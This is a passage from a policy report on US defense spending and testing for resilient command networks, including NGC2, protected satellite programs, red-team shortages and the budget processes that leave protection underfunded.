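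These shortages limit what testers can conclude from a good result. The Navy finished the main operational test of its new airborne jammer in December 2024. The ranges could not provide a complex enough signal environment or the most advanced enemy systems, so DOT&E supplemented the flights with simulation. It concluded that the new jammer was at least as effective as the old one against the threats on the ranges, but this does not establish how well it would work against newer threats.

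Simulation can fill some of the gaps. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* reports that a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible, because testers could not reproduce dense enemy defenses in the open air. Security, safety and policy also rule out full live testing against one important threat to satellites, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E finished more than 50 detailed threat models with electronic warfare functions and supplied test sites with 21 new systems that imitate threats. But it still warns that rivals develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated models of them.

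Red teams have been scarce for years. In fiscal year 2018, some assessments had no red team available, and the best teams had more work than they could do. DOT&E reported shortages again in 2022 and asked for more teams in 2023 and 2025. In 2011, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered realistic demonstrations of fighting through cyberattacks and using alternate modes, but these were still not routine in 2018. DOT&E noted in 2023 that US Indo-Pacific Command had led a move from training exercises toward mission rehearsals with more realistic threats. This shift further increases the demand for red teams.

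### NGC2 in the field

The Army's 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 in monthly Ivy Sting exercises from August 2025 to March 2026, then in the division-level Ivy Mass exercise in May. In the last quarter of the fiscal year, Project Convergence Capstone 6 tested the division's prototype with its subordinate units under combat-like conditions. The 25th Infantry Division tested the competing software on older C2 Fix hardware during 2026.

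The most specific published result is still from early 2026, when Army evaluators called the transport layer in an Ivy Sting exercise "resilient and effective", although the exercise had not fully stressed it. According to GAO, the evaluators also reported progress in AI applications and in sharing data with allies, and planned to profile how well the system would survive new threats.

Frequent exercises find problems, such as the soldiers' confusion over partial jamming at Ivy Mass. Meanwhile, in June 2026 the Army aimed to connect two divisions through NGC2 by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). After Capstone 6, it moved to extend NGC2 across the force (Quinn, 2026, *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign*). Early fielding gives soldiers time to learn the system and report faults, but it also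 means that a weakness found later could affect many more units.

### What a convincing combined test would include

A convincing test would cover the whole chain, from the drone's camera to the order at the guns. Testers would set the pass mark beforehand. For example, they might require that 90 percent of real targets produce a correct fire order within two minutes and that no more than one order in ten is for a decoy. They would first measure the system undisturbed, then under each attack alone, and then under several attacks at once.

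The order of attacks also matters. Jamming the ground radar before a decoy appears removes a sensor that might have exposed the decoy, while jamming it afterwards may achieve little. DOT&E wants simulations to include cyber and spectrum effects and to allow attacks in sequence. DARPA's SABER program lets its red team combine methods, but only to affect a vehicle through its AI. A red team testing a command network should be free to attack any part of it, including the backup radios and the people.

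The network would also need its normal defenders, and staff who did not know when an attack would come. Some staffs would work with the AI and others without it, so that testers could see whether it still helped once the enemy had deceived it. Testers would record what was really in the wood, what each sensor reported, and when each person accepted or overruled a recommendation. They would keep measuring after the attack ended, until the system had removed the false data and returned to full service.

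One successful run would prove little. A system would have to pass 29 out of 29 independent runs to show with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, since 0.9^29 is about 0.05. Jamming, spoofing, intrusion and decoys can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. Testing each combination 29 times would take 464 runs, and varying the order or strength of the attacks would add more. An army could do all the runs in simulation, then repeat the worst cases and a few random ones in the field. If the field results were much worse than the simulated ones, the simulation would be unreliable for the other combinations too.

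Many details would have to stay secret, including the jammers' frequencies and the flaws the red team exploited. The Army could still publish the pass mark, the number of runs and the kinds of attack it combined. Congress could then see whether a phrase like "resilient and effective" described a network under heavy attack or just a busy one.

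## What defense budgets request for resilience

Untested links, scarce red teams and unfinished security controls suggest that armed forces spend too little on protection. American budget figures support this conclusion in some areas and contradict it in others, depending partly on how "underfunded" is defined.

### What "underfunded" can mean

An army's budget may be too small to meet its own stated requirements. Calculating the shortfall takes a written requirement, the cost of meeting it and the amount budgeted, but no estimate of how likely a war is. If an army says it needs 1,000 jam-resistant radios at $50,000 each and has budgeted $30 million, it is $20 million short. An army can also miss a requirement for reasons other than money. US forces have far fewer M-code GPS receivers than the million they may need, partly because of technical problems and late tests.

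An army can meet every written requirement and still spend less on protection than the risk justifies. More protection is worth buying as long as it prevents more expected harm than it costs. Suppose losing a network would do $20 billion of harm and the chance of losing it is 10 percent. Spending $100 million to lower that chance to 9 percent prevents $200 million of expected harm. If a further $100 million lowers it only to 8.7 percent, it prevents $60 million and is not worth spending. For a real network, an analyst would need to know how likely an attack is, how much each defense lowers the chance of failure and how much harm a failure would do. Tests under combined attack could measure how much each defense helps, but armies publish very few such results.

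The weakest argument that protection is underfunded is that it makes up a small share of spending on the system it protects. This is also the easiest claim to check, because it takes only two budget totals. Switching on access controls in NGC2, for example, may cost very little compared with buying its radios, yet it protects the whole network. A falling share is more informative than a small one, because it can mean that a system is growing faster than its defenses.

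### Why the total is hard to find

The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, contains 1,881 budget lines for equipment and research, according to a Department of Defense (2026) summary of major weapons. Funding for protection is spread across many of them. A budget line for radios funds the case, the battery and the frequency hopping together, and one for aircraft may include a jam-resistant GPS receiver.

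Some budget lines also combine attack and defense. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the Pentagon's research and development lines, including five for Army electronic warfare research. Total funding for those five rises from $259 million enacted for 2026 to $297 million requested for 2027, but the list does not show how much is for jamming an enemy and how much is for resisting enemy jamming.

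Even a named effort can have several budget totals. The Pentagon requested over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. The R-1 shows $413 million that year in the two lines named after the concept. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives about $103 million for Mission Command Applications, a program that buys CJADC2 software. All three figures can be right because each covers different spending. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding CJADC2 investments or tracking progress, so there is no agreed definition of which spending to count.

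Classified programs make up $58.7 billion, or 17 percent, of the 2027 research request, and 43 percent of the Space Force's part. Some of that money may well pay for jam-resistant links. Any public total for protection spending is therefore a minimum, and if a public budget line shrinks, the money may have moved into a classified program.

The 2027 figures are only requests. Congress passed a stopgap measure to fund the government until December 11, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). In late October, Seamus Daniels noted in *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (2026) that Congress still had to act on defense funding and on a separate reconciliation bill. The Pentagon wants $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion request to come from the reconciliation bill, and some programs depend entirely on that money.

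### What NGC2's $3.3 billion buys

NGC2 has the clearest public breakdown of a military decision system's cost. GAO compiled it from the Army's 2026 budget request:

| Layer | Request for fiscal year 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application | $215 million | 6% |
| Data | $140 million | 4% |
| Infrastructure | $1,211 million | 37% |
| Transport | $1,742 million | 53% |
| Total | $3,308 million | 100% |

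More than half the money is for moving information between users, which is evidence against the simple claim that the Army underfunds communications to buy software. The total was also about $1.2 billion, or more than 50%, higher than in 2025 on the same budget lines.

The breakdown does not show how much jam resistance the Army is buying. The transport layer includes protected satellite links, but also equipment that would cost nearly as much if nobody jammed it. Jam resistance would come to $174 million if it accounts for a tenth of the layer's cost, or $581 million if it accounts for a third. Some resilience is in other layers too, since the infrastructure money helps buy units' local computers.

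It is also unclear whether the Army can afford to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2. GAO found that the Army had no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. Equipping one division costs over $1 billion, so the divisions alone would cost at least $11 billion, before maintenance and replacements. An Army budget group had identified over $11 billion in planned future funding that could move to NGC2. That is about enough for the divisions if they all cost the same to equip, but Army officials expect armored divisions to cost more than airborne ones.

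Army officials told GAO that Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) would cost several billion dollars a year, assuming the Army equips two units annually. At that pace it would equip 12 units from 2027 through 2032. Together with the 4th Infantry Division, that makes 13, two short of the Army's goal of 15. This is modest evidence of a shortfall against a stated requirement, although the Army calls the goal tentative and could equip units faster. GAO wants the 2028 budget request to include a first estimate of the program's lifetime cost, and the Pentagon agreed.

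For 2027, the Army requested $3.7 billion for NGC2 and a related network replacement called C2NOW, according to Munoz in *Pentagon budget 2027*. ExecutiveGov puts the figure at $3.8 billion and reports that the money would equip two divisions with the full system. Both figures may cover different budget lines from GAO's $3.3 billion, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth.

### A jam-resistant satellite program in two budgets

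The Space Force's Protected Tactical Service is easier to track in the budget because its main purpose is to resist jamming. It develops satellite communications for troops in areas where an enemy is jamming, and a companion program, the Protected Tactical Enterprise Service, develops the ground system. The 2026 requests come from HigherGov's *Protected Tactical Service (PTS)* and *Protected Tactical Enterprise Service (PTES)*, and the other figures come from the R-1.

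| Millions of dollars | 2025 actual | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Tactical Service | 390.6 | 571.9 | 428.7 | 449.4 |
| Ground system | 74.8 | 114.4 | 96.6 | 155.9 |
| Total | 465.4 | 686.3 | 525.3 | 605.3 |

Congress provided 23 percent less for the program in 2026 than the Pentagon requested. The 2027 request is 15 percent above the amount Congress enacted for 2026 but 12 percent below the 2026 request.

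A canceled satellite may explain part of the cut. The 2026 request included $273 million for a version called PTS-R, which was not due to launch until fiscal year 2031, and $239 million for the newer PTS-G, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Cancels Major Tactical SATCOM Competition*. The Space Force dropped PTS-R in July 2025. Munoz reports in *US Space Force kills protected satcom programme, consolidates effort* that it wanted to field anti-jam technology faster. But Congress cut the satellite line by $143 million, about half the PTS-R request, so the cancellation alone does not account for the change. For 2027, PTS-G would receive $150 million of the $449 million, according to ExecutiveBiz.

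Total spending on satellite communications would more than double, from $4.1 billion in 2026 to $8.6 billion in 2027. The two protected programs equal 13 percent of that total in 2026 and 7 percent in 2027, even though their own funding would rise. Other satellites may also resist jamming or provide useful extra paths, so the drop does not prove a shortfall. The 2027 request includes $1.6 billion for the Proliferated LEO SATCOM program, according to Breaking Defense (2026). How much resilience the program adds depends partly on whether its satellites share software with the ones troops already use.

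The Space Development Agency's Transport Layer, a group of low-orbit satellites that relay military data, is a part of the satellite network with less secure funding. In 2026 the Space Force ended funding for the third batch, about 140 satellites, and Congress restored $500 million. The 2027 request again leaves out future batches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Budget Cuts SDA's Data Transport Funding*. The Space Force plans to move the work into a new effort, and the R-1 lists $1.49 billion for a Space Data Network. That $1.49 billion depends entirely on the reconciliation bill, while the $2.1 billion for CJADC2 software and support is in the regular budget. If Congress passes only the regular budget, commanders could get the software without some of the satellites meant to carry its data.

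In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends nearly $92 billion above the Pentagon's regular request. The priorities it names include munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding, but not protected communications, although the committee notes that its list is incomplete. It also warns that one-time funding will not be enough, which applies to a satellite network as much as to munitions.

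### Looking for AI security

SABER, DARPA's program for attacking military AI under realistic conditions, is much harder to trace. Congress provided $4.79 billion for DARPA in 2026, and the Pentagon requested $5.04 billion for 2027, an increase of about 5 percent. The 2027 request has only nine lines, with names such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Emerging Opportunities", and none mentions SABER or AI security. SABER's share could therefore have doubled or halved without the change appearing in the R-1. DARPA also replaced most of its line names between 2025 and 2026, which makes longer comparisons difficult.

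The public figure for SABER is Kitware's $3.9 million contract, which runs for two years and so averages about $2 million a year. The Pentagon has requested over $1.5 billion in 2027 for wider access to Palantir's Maven software, or roughly $770 for every dollar of Kitware's yearly average.

That ratio is nearly meaningless because the contract pays one company for its part of a research program, while the Maven request covers a year of software access across the force. DARPA also has to pay for SABER's other participants, vehicles and test sites, and some of Maven's cost presumably goes to security that Palantir builds in. According to DefenseScoop, Palantir's Maven contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, less than the Pentagon now requests for Maven in a single year. Even these two figures are hard to compare, because the ceiling limits what the government may order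 under one contract, while the request is what it hopes to spend.

The Maven money belongs to Mission Command Applications, a program that would grow from about $240 million in 2026 to over $2 billion in 2027 and stay above $1.9 billion a year through 2031. The part most clearly meant for degraded communications is $60 million, about 3 percent of the 2027 request, for a virtual command center that people with poor connections can open in a browser. The rest may also fund some protection, since officials promise "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but they give no separate amount for it.

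A 2019 estimate put security's share of AI funding below 1 percent. DARPA was just starting GARD that year, and GenAI.mil was six years away. The estimate is useful as history, but AI funding and the part spent on security have both changed since then, and no one can update the estimate from the public budget lines.

Spending on the systems that need protection could soon grow enormously. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget would rise from $226 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027, while a separate Pentagon line, Cyber Security Research, would fall from $30.3 million to $18.6 million. All but $1 billion of the group's 2027 budget depends on the reconciliation bill, but even $1 billion would be more than four times the 2026 figure. The new weapons will presumably include some protection of their own, so the Cyber Security Research line doesn't cover all spending on protection.

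### Which lines grow and which shrink

Other lines relevant to protection also move in both directions:

| Millions of dollars | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive cyber operations for space | 98.0 | 481.3 | +391% |
| Central investment in test equipment and ranges | 807.5 | 1,153.8 | +43% |
| Army handheld and backpack radios | 477.8 | 519.8 | +9% |
| Satellite navigation and timing | 1,293.9 | 1,252.0 | −3% |
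| Army research on command networks and their security (six lines) | 338.1 | 111.6 | −67% |
| The Pentagon's test office | 336.1 | 112.4 | −67% |

The nearly fivefold rise in funding for space cyber defense is good evidence that the Pentagon doesn't neglect protection everywhere. The Army's research cuts suggest neglect in some areas, but comparing a request with an enacted budget exaggerates them, because Congress usually adds research money that the Pentagon didn't request. The Department of Defense cites these additions as a main reason its overall science budget appears to shrink. The additions can't easily explain the full cut to these six Army research lines, which fall by 67 percent, compared with 30 percent for Army science funding as a whole. The Army may have moved some of the work to electronic warfare, where research funding rises.

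Navigation funding is almost unchanged, as Janes also reports, but nearly $680 million of it has shifted from research to buying two new GPS satellites. The Space Force's research line for military GPS receivers had $152 million in 2026 and would get none under the 2027 request. The work may have moved elsewhere or be nearly finished, but receivers that can use the stronger regional signal are still in development. The OCX ground system failed despite costing billions, so more money would not necessarily have brought that signal sooner.

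The evidence of a shortfall against stated needs is strongest for testing. DOT&E has repeatedly asked for more red teams and more realistic jammers, but the 2027 request would cut its account by two-thirds. It would eliminate the line for operational test activities and analyses and cut live-fire testing from $108 million to $11 million, plus $9 million under a different office. The "Assessments and Evaluations" line, which has paid for checks of weapons' cyber vulnerabilities, had $1.3 million in 2026 and would get nothing in 2027.

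The increase for test equipment and ranges partly offsets these cuts. If the Pentagon spends it on the jammers that DOT&E asked for, future tests could be harder than today's. But the R-1 does not list what the money would buy, and the Pentagon names hypersonic defense among its main research priorities. Testing with new jammers would also require people to plan the attacks and judge the results, and the test office has already lost most of its civilian posts.

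## Why resilience loses out in budget submissions

The Pentagon's budget request to Congress shows which projects were kept after bargaining inside the department, but not which ones commanders wanted and didn't get. Officials and analysts offer several reasons why protection might be left out of the request, and documented cases support some of them much better than others.

### From a command's need to an appropriation

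Suppose the US command responsible for the Pacific wants a jam-resistant backup link so that Army missile batteries can receive target reports from Navy ships. The command would direct the forces in a war, but it buys little equipment itself, so it has to state the need and persuade a service to pay for the link.

The service weighs the link against its other plans and lists the projects it wants, with their costs, in a program objective memorandum. The Pentagon's leaders review these lists, and the White House submits a combined budget. Congress then passes an authorization act, which sets policy and approves amounts, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. According to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), almost two years can pass between a project's first appearance in a memorandum and its funding.

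| Step | Who decides | How the backup link can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The Pacific command | It asks for "resilient communications", which nobody can price |
| Proposal | The Army or the Navy | Each expects the other to pay |
| Review | The Pentagon's leaders | Reviewers see a total for radios, not what the total buys |
| Submission | The White House | It puts the link in a one-time bill that may not pass |
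| Appropriation | Congress | It cuts the link, or passes a stopgap that bars new programs |

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is supposed to supervise technology development across the Pentagon, but its officials told GAO that they receive only summary figures for the services' research budgets and usually have less than two weeks to review them. If Army planners replaced the backup link with more ordinary radios at the same total cost, a reviewer who saw only the total would not notice.

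Congress changes the budget request in public, and its committees often disagree. *FY2027 Defense Budget* (Gettinger, 2026) reports that the House authorization bill added $1.7 billion to the fiscal year 2027 request for selected weapon systems, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less than the request. The steps before the request reaches Congress are mostly hidden, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a service rejected a link like this one or no command asked for it. That makes any explanation for missing protection hard to test.

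### Ten units or eight

Suppose $10 million buys either ten unprotected units at $1 million each or eight protected ones at $1.25 million each. If each unprotected unit has a 50 percent chance of working under attack and each protected one has an 80 percent chance, an average of 5 unprotected units will work, compared with 6.4 protected ones. But a budget table shows the number of units bought, so the better purchase looks like a 20 percent cut.

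The gap widens if the task needs a minimum number of units. If it needs at least five, and units fail independently, the unprotected force succeeds 62 percent of the time and the protected force 94 percent. A budget office could print these figures beside the quantities, but would need test results to calculate them.

In peacetime all ten unprotected units work, so the service that bought them has two more to use every day until a war starts. A 2011 warning from Paul Kaminski, then chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, fits this explanation. He said US forces were "falling way short" in preparing to fight without full access to networks and navigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he praised the Marine Corps' training of individual marines but said preparation got worse at each higher level of command. One possible reason is that a marine can practice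 with a dead radio for an afternoon, while switching off a headquarters' network disrupts everyone using it.

Kaminski's warning was more about training than purchases, and programs with hidden benefits do not always lose out in budgets. The 2027 request would raise funding for space cyber defense nearly fivefold, although its benefit is just as hard to see when there is no attack.

### A need without an owner

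Resilience depends on radios, software, satellites and training that belong to different offices. The Joint Fires Network shows what can happen to a need that crosses such boundaries. It gives commanders in several services strike-planning tools and a shared picture of targets. Commanders asked for it, but no service clearly had the job of developing it, so the research and engineering office led the prototype. The Air Force is now due to take over, so the lack of an owner mainly delayed the network rather than ending it. The example is indirect, because the network is a system that needs protection rather than a means of protecting others.

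Alternatives to GPS had the opposite problem. Several services were investing in them, and members of Congress wanted the work consolidated, but the research and engineering office could not order it. When no office is responsible for a need, there can evidently be too many projects as well as too few. Some of that duplication may be useful, because two different navigation systems are less likely to share a flaw.

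In January 2020, the Pentagon chartered a team to coordinate CJADC2, the concept for linking sensors and forces across the services, and to recommend how to divide resources, but no owner controlled the money. Five years later, GAO found no framework for guiding investments, and at least eight of the 11 combatant commands had their own large data-sharing projects. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the concept. Some commands, including Indo-Pacific Command, wanted guidance on which capabilities to prioritize. The team's leaders said that some of the main obstacles, such as excessive secrecy, were beyond their authority. GAO concluded that services typically put their own programs ahead of joint ones.

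The Washington Times (2026) wrote that critical capabilities go underfunded, even when troops request them, because the research office lacks authority. GAO's evidence is narrower. Officials told its auditors of "several instances" in which no service budgeted for a ready technology that commanders wanted, but GAO gives no count or total cost. These officials also had an incentive to report such cases, since they were seeking more power over the services' budgets.

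The research office had not used all its influence. It names critical technology areas, including AI and integrated networks, but it had never told the services how much to invest in each, so nobody can say how far a service falls short. Congress shares the responsibility because its fiscal year 2020 authorization act removed the office's power to supervise how the Pentagon divides research money.

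### When another service gets the benefit

A service can also turn down a link that is good value for the military as a whole. Suppose the backup link would cost $100 million and would be worth $60 million to the Navy and $90 million to the Army. Together they would gain $50 million, but the Navy would lose $40 million if it paid the full cost, so it spends the money on something else. If the two split the cost evenly, the Navy would gain $10 million and the Army $40 million.

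The Pentagon tried to pay for such work centrally with the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which it created in 2021 to close gaps between the services through joint experiments. The research and engineering office provided the money, and the services ran the projects. Army officials told GAO that they first understood this as "free money" on top of their own research budget. In fiscal year 2024, the office made clear that it would offset the money with cuts elsewhere in the services' research. Navy officials complained that the projects the office chose did not always match the Navy's priorities.

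In June 2025 the Pentagon proposed canceling the program. The services' complaints are consistent with each judging a joint project by its own gain. But an official said the program was canceled because it was no longer a priority for senior leaders, so the case does not prove that the services caused the cancellation.

### Results that arrive after the request

Test results often come too late for the budget they should influence. The Army learned at Ivy Mass in May 2026 that soldiers mistook partial jamming for faulty equipment. If it had decided to buy a jamming detector for every vehicle, the 2028 budget would normally have been its first chance to request the money. That fiscal year starts on October 1, 2027, 17 months after the exercise, and an enemy could change its jammers in the meantime.

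The delay matters less when the fix is cheap. After the Army's security memo on NGC2 in September 2025, Anduril said it had switched on access controls already in its software, which did not have to wait for a new budget. Soldiers can also learn to recognize partial jamming without new hardware. The two-year cycle is therefore a good explanation for missing antennas and receivers, but not for missing passwords and logs.

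Congress has also created a way around part of the delay. Since fiscal year 2022, a program called APFIT has paid for first production runs of finished technology before the normal budget can fund them. It is open only to small businesses and to companies with at most $500 million in defense contracts, so it could help a small antenna maker but not a large radio supplier.

Shortening the budget cycle for everything would weaken congressional oversight. GAO notes that planning two years ahead can hinder innovation but also gives Congress the information it needs for that oversight.

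### Software, training and the war with Iran

Operation and maintenance accounts pay for fuel, repairs, training and much of the software that commands use. The 2026 war with Iran drained them. Outside estimates of the war's cost range from $34 billion to more than $42 billion. By May the Army was $4 billion to $6 billion short, according to ABC News' *Army cuts training as service is short billions of dollars* (2026). One corps of about 70,000 soldiers faced losing roughly half its budget and planned to reduce pilots' flying to the required minimum. Border missions, National Guard deployments and higher personnel costs also contributed to the shortfall.

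Relief was slow. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion, including $67.15 billion for the military (Zengerle, 2026, *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*). The stopgap bill that the House passed around the start of September left out the war money (Gould, 2026, *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks*). In late November the Pentagon was still seeking tens of billions of dollars (Prior, 2026, *Pentagon Funding Crisis Gives Democrats Leverage To Kill Iran War Spending*). That month the Air Force's top officer said budget uncertainty was affecting maintenance (Aviation Week, *Budget Impasse Will Impact USAF Readiness, Chief Warns*).

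Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that AI software is likely to come last when it competes with flight hours and repairs for the same money. He is chief operating officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, an interest he discloses in the article. He points out that the June request included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" but no dedicated funding for the AI software that two presidential directives had called for that month. He wants Congress to add a budget line for it.

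The squeeze on training is well documented, but Lackey names no software purchase that a command canceled because of it, and the number of Maven users doubled over roughly the same period. Lackey's argument also concerns AI software in general. A budget line that paid for more planning tools would add to what needs protection unless part of the money went to access controls, local copies and testing.

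The cuts to training may damage resilience more than any cut to software. At Fort Irwin, the opposing force copes with the loss of its digital maps because its soldiers constantly practice on backup radios. Units that cancel exercises lose that practice, but canceling them doesn't reduce any budget line for protection.

### Robustness that companies cannot sell

DARPA's *AI Forge* argues that commercial products aren't robust enough for military use. If they were, military buyers could avoid some of these problems. The document sets research goals for a program that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that works with AI companies. Military AI has to work in life-or-death situations, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification. DARPA says these problems remain "underfunded and under-explored"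 because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

DARPA gives no spending figures, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it funds such research. Still, the reasoning is sound for attacks that civilians rarely face. Few commercial customers will pay extra for a recognizer that resists being fooled by tanks painted to deceive it, or for an AI agent that must never leak data between classification levels.

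The case for military spending is weaker for attacks that businesses also face. AI companies have spent heavily on resisting prompt injection because hidden instructions also threaten customers' email and bank accounts. *AI Forge* includes a project to record where every part of an AI system came from and what changed between versions, which a bank or hospital would also want. An army can therefore save its own money for needs that businesses don't share, such as making the same checks work over a jammed 10 kbit/s link.

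### Reasons to buy something else

Officials who leave protection out may be making a reasonable choice. In the example of ten units or eight, the protected force is better only if an attack is likely enough. Let q be the chance that the enemy attacks the units in a way the protection could stop, and suppose every unit works if no such attack comes. The average number of working units is then

unprotected: 10 × (1 − q) + 5 × q = 10 − 5q

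protected: 8 × (1 − q) + 6.4 × q = 8 − 1.6q

The protected force is the better purchase when q is above about 59 percent. The ten unprotected units are better against a militia with no jammers, but q is probably well above the threshold against China or Russia, which train for electronic warfare. A service buys one set of equipment for both kinds of war, and its planners may honestly disagree about which is more likely.

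Military services may also have more urgent shortages. The Senate Appropriations Committee says that US operations in 2026 showed munitions stocks were too low. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* says the committee's bill would spend $47.2 billion on additional munitions and faster production. A battery that has run out of missiles gains little from a jam-resistant link, although a battery that fires at decoys also wastes its missiles.

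There is also a good case for cheap commercial networks. Starlink gave Ukraine's troops far more capacity than they could have built themselves. But relying on it for everything would be a mistake. A force could send video over commercial satellites and buy a small protected link for target reports.

Delay can also make sense when a defense does not yet work well. The Senate committee warns against multiyear contracts for programs with immature designs, because such contracts tie up money the Pentagon may need elsewhere. The canceled OCX control system for GPS shows how much an immature design can cost. The limits of adversarial training are another reason for caution. But waiting is expensive for equipment that lasts decades, such as radios whose cryptographic keys are hard to replace.

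### What the remedies have changed

A separate budget line is the simplest remedy for the counting problem, since it lets Congress see the protection it is buying. In fiscal year 2023, 42 of 50 projects in three joint prototyping programs with central funding of this kind moved into a service's regular programs, according to GAO, including 19 of 23 from the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve. A transfer does not mean the service later bought the technology in useful numbers, however, and the Pentagon proposed canceling the reserve despite these results. A visible line is also easier to cut, as Congress showed when it gave the jam-resistant Protected Tactical Service program less than the Pentagon requested for 2026.

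The Senate committee notes that stopgap bills do not extend programs funded through one-time reconciliation bills. Nearly a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's defense money. A separate line for protection in a reconciliation bill would identify the spending but would not provide steady funding.

Congress can also make a program's money depend on proof of security. According to The Washington Times, it held back half of NGC2's continued funding until the Pentagon supplied detailed spending plans and showed with "high assurance" that the system was secure. The Army has since described scans and technical reviews for every application on the platform. The condition may have helped, but the Army had already begun to fix the problems described in its own memo, so it is hard to tell how much. Services have a strong reason to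 meet such conditions because they already want the money. This approach still requires testers who can judge the proof, and the 2027 request would cut the Pentagon's test office by two-thirds.

GAO's main proposal is to let the research and engineering office certify the services' research budgets. Each service would submit its proposed budget by January 31 of the year before the fiscal year begins, and the office would judge whether it was adequate. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress about any budget found inadequate. The Army, Navy and Air Force object because they expect delays, extra work and less freedom to set their own priorities. Air Force officials added that the office already receives more data than it has the staff to analyze.

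Three other parts of the Pentagon already have the power to certify budgets, covering testing, cybersecurity and information technology. Shortages of red teams and realistic jammers have continued despite certification of test budgets, and cyber weaknesses are still the main reason systems fail survivability ratings. These gaps might have been larger without certification, but it has not closed them. An office can also certify a budget as adequate in total even when the funding for protection within it is inadequate.

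Congress seems to be moving toward a weaker measure. An early House Armed Services Committee text would have given the research office certification power and required standards for adequate science and technology spending. The committee released the final authorization bill on December 8, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The corresponding section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is titled "Budget review and guidance". The bill also has sections on hardening weapons against cyberattack and on a trial of automated data security for AI systems, but an authorization act cannot fund either.

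Both chambers also proposed consolidating responsibility for scattered work. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks. A House bill would put one official in charge of positioning, navigation and timing programs across the services, according to MeriTalk. The CJADC2 team's experience suggests that such officials will achieve little if they can only coordinate and recommend. They would need control over at least some of the money.

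Commanders can also take a need that a service has rejected to Congress, because US law requires service chiefs and combatant commanders to send it lists of priorities that the president's budget left out. In 2021 Indo-Pacific Command listed about $230 million for the missile defense of Guam, and the Pentagon's own request for fiscal year 2023 included about $890 million for it. China's growing missile force might have led to that increase even without the list. Money that Congress adds from a list usually lasts one year, so it could pay for the Pacific command's backup link but not for the crews, spare parts and software updates the link would need afterwards.
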